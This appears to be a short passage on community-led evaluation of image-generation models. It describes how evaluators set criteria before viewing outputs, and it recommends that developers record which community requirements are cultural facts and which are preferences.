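Communities are best placed to judge what a wedding or a coffee pot should look like. In *Back to the Communities*, evaluators write down what a picture should and should not include before they see any, then generate at least three pictures per prompt. Writing the criteria first makes it harder for the model's output to influence them. Communities also have preferences that go beyond accuracy. For example, Fanar's test checks whether clothing is suitably modest, a standard that some people in the region may not share.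 A developer who adopts a community's requirements should therefore record which are facts about the culture and which are preferences, so that users can change the preferences without losing the facts.
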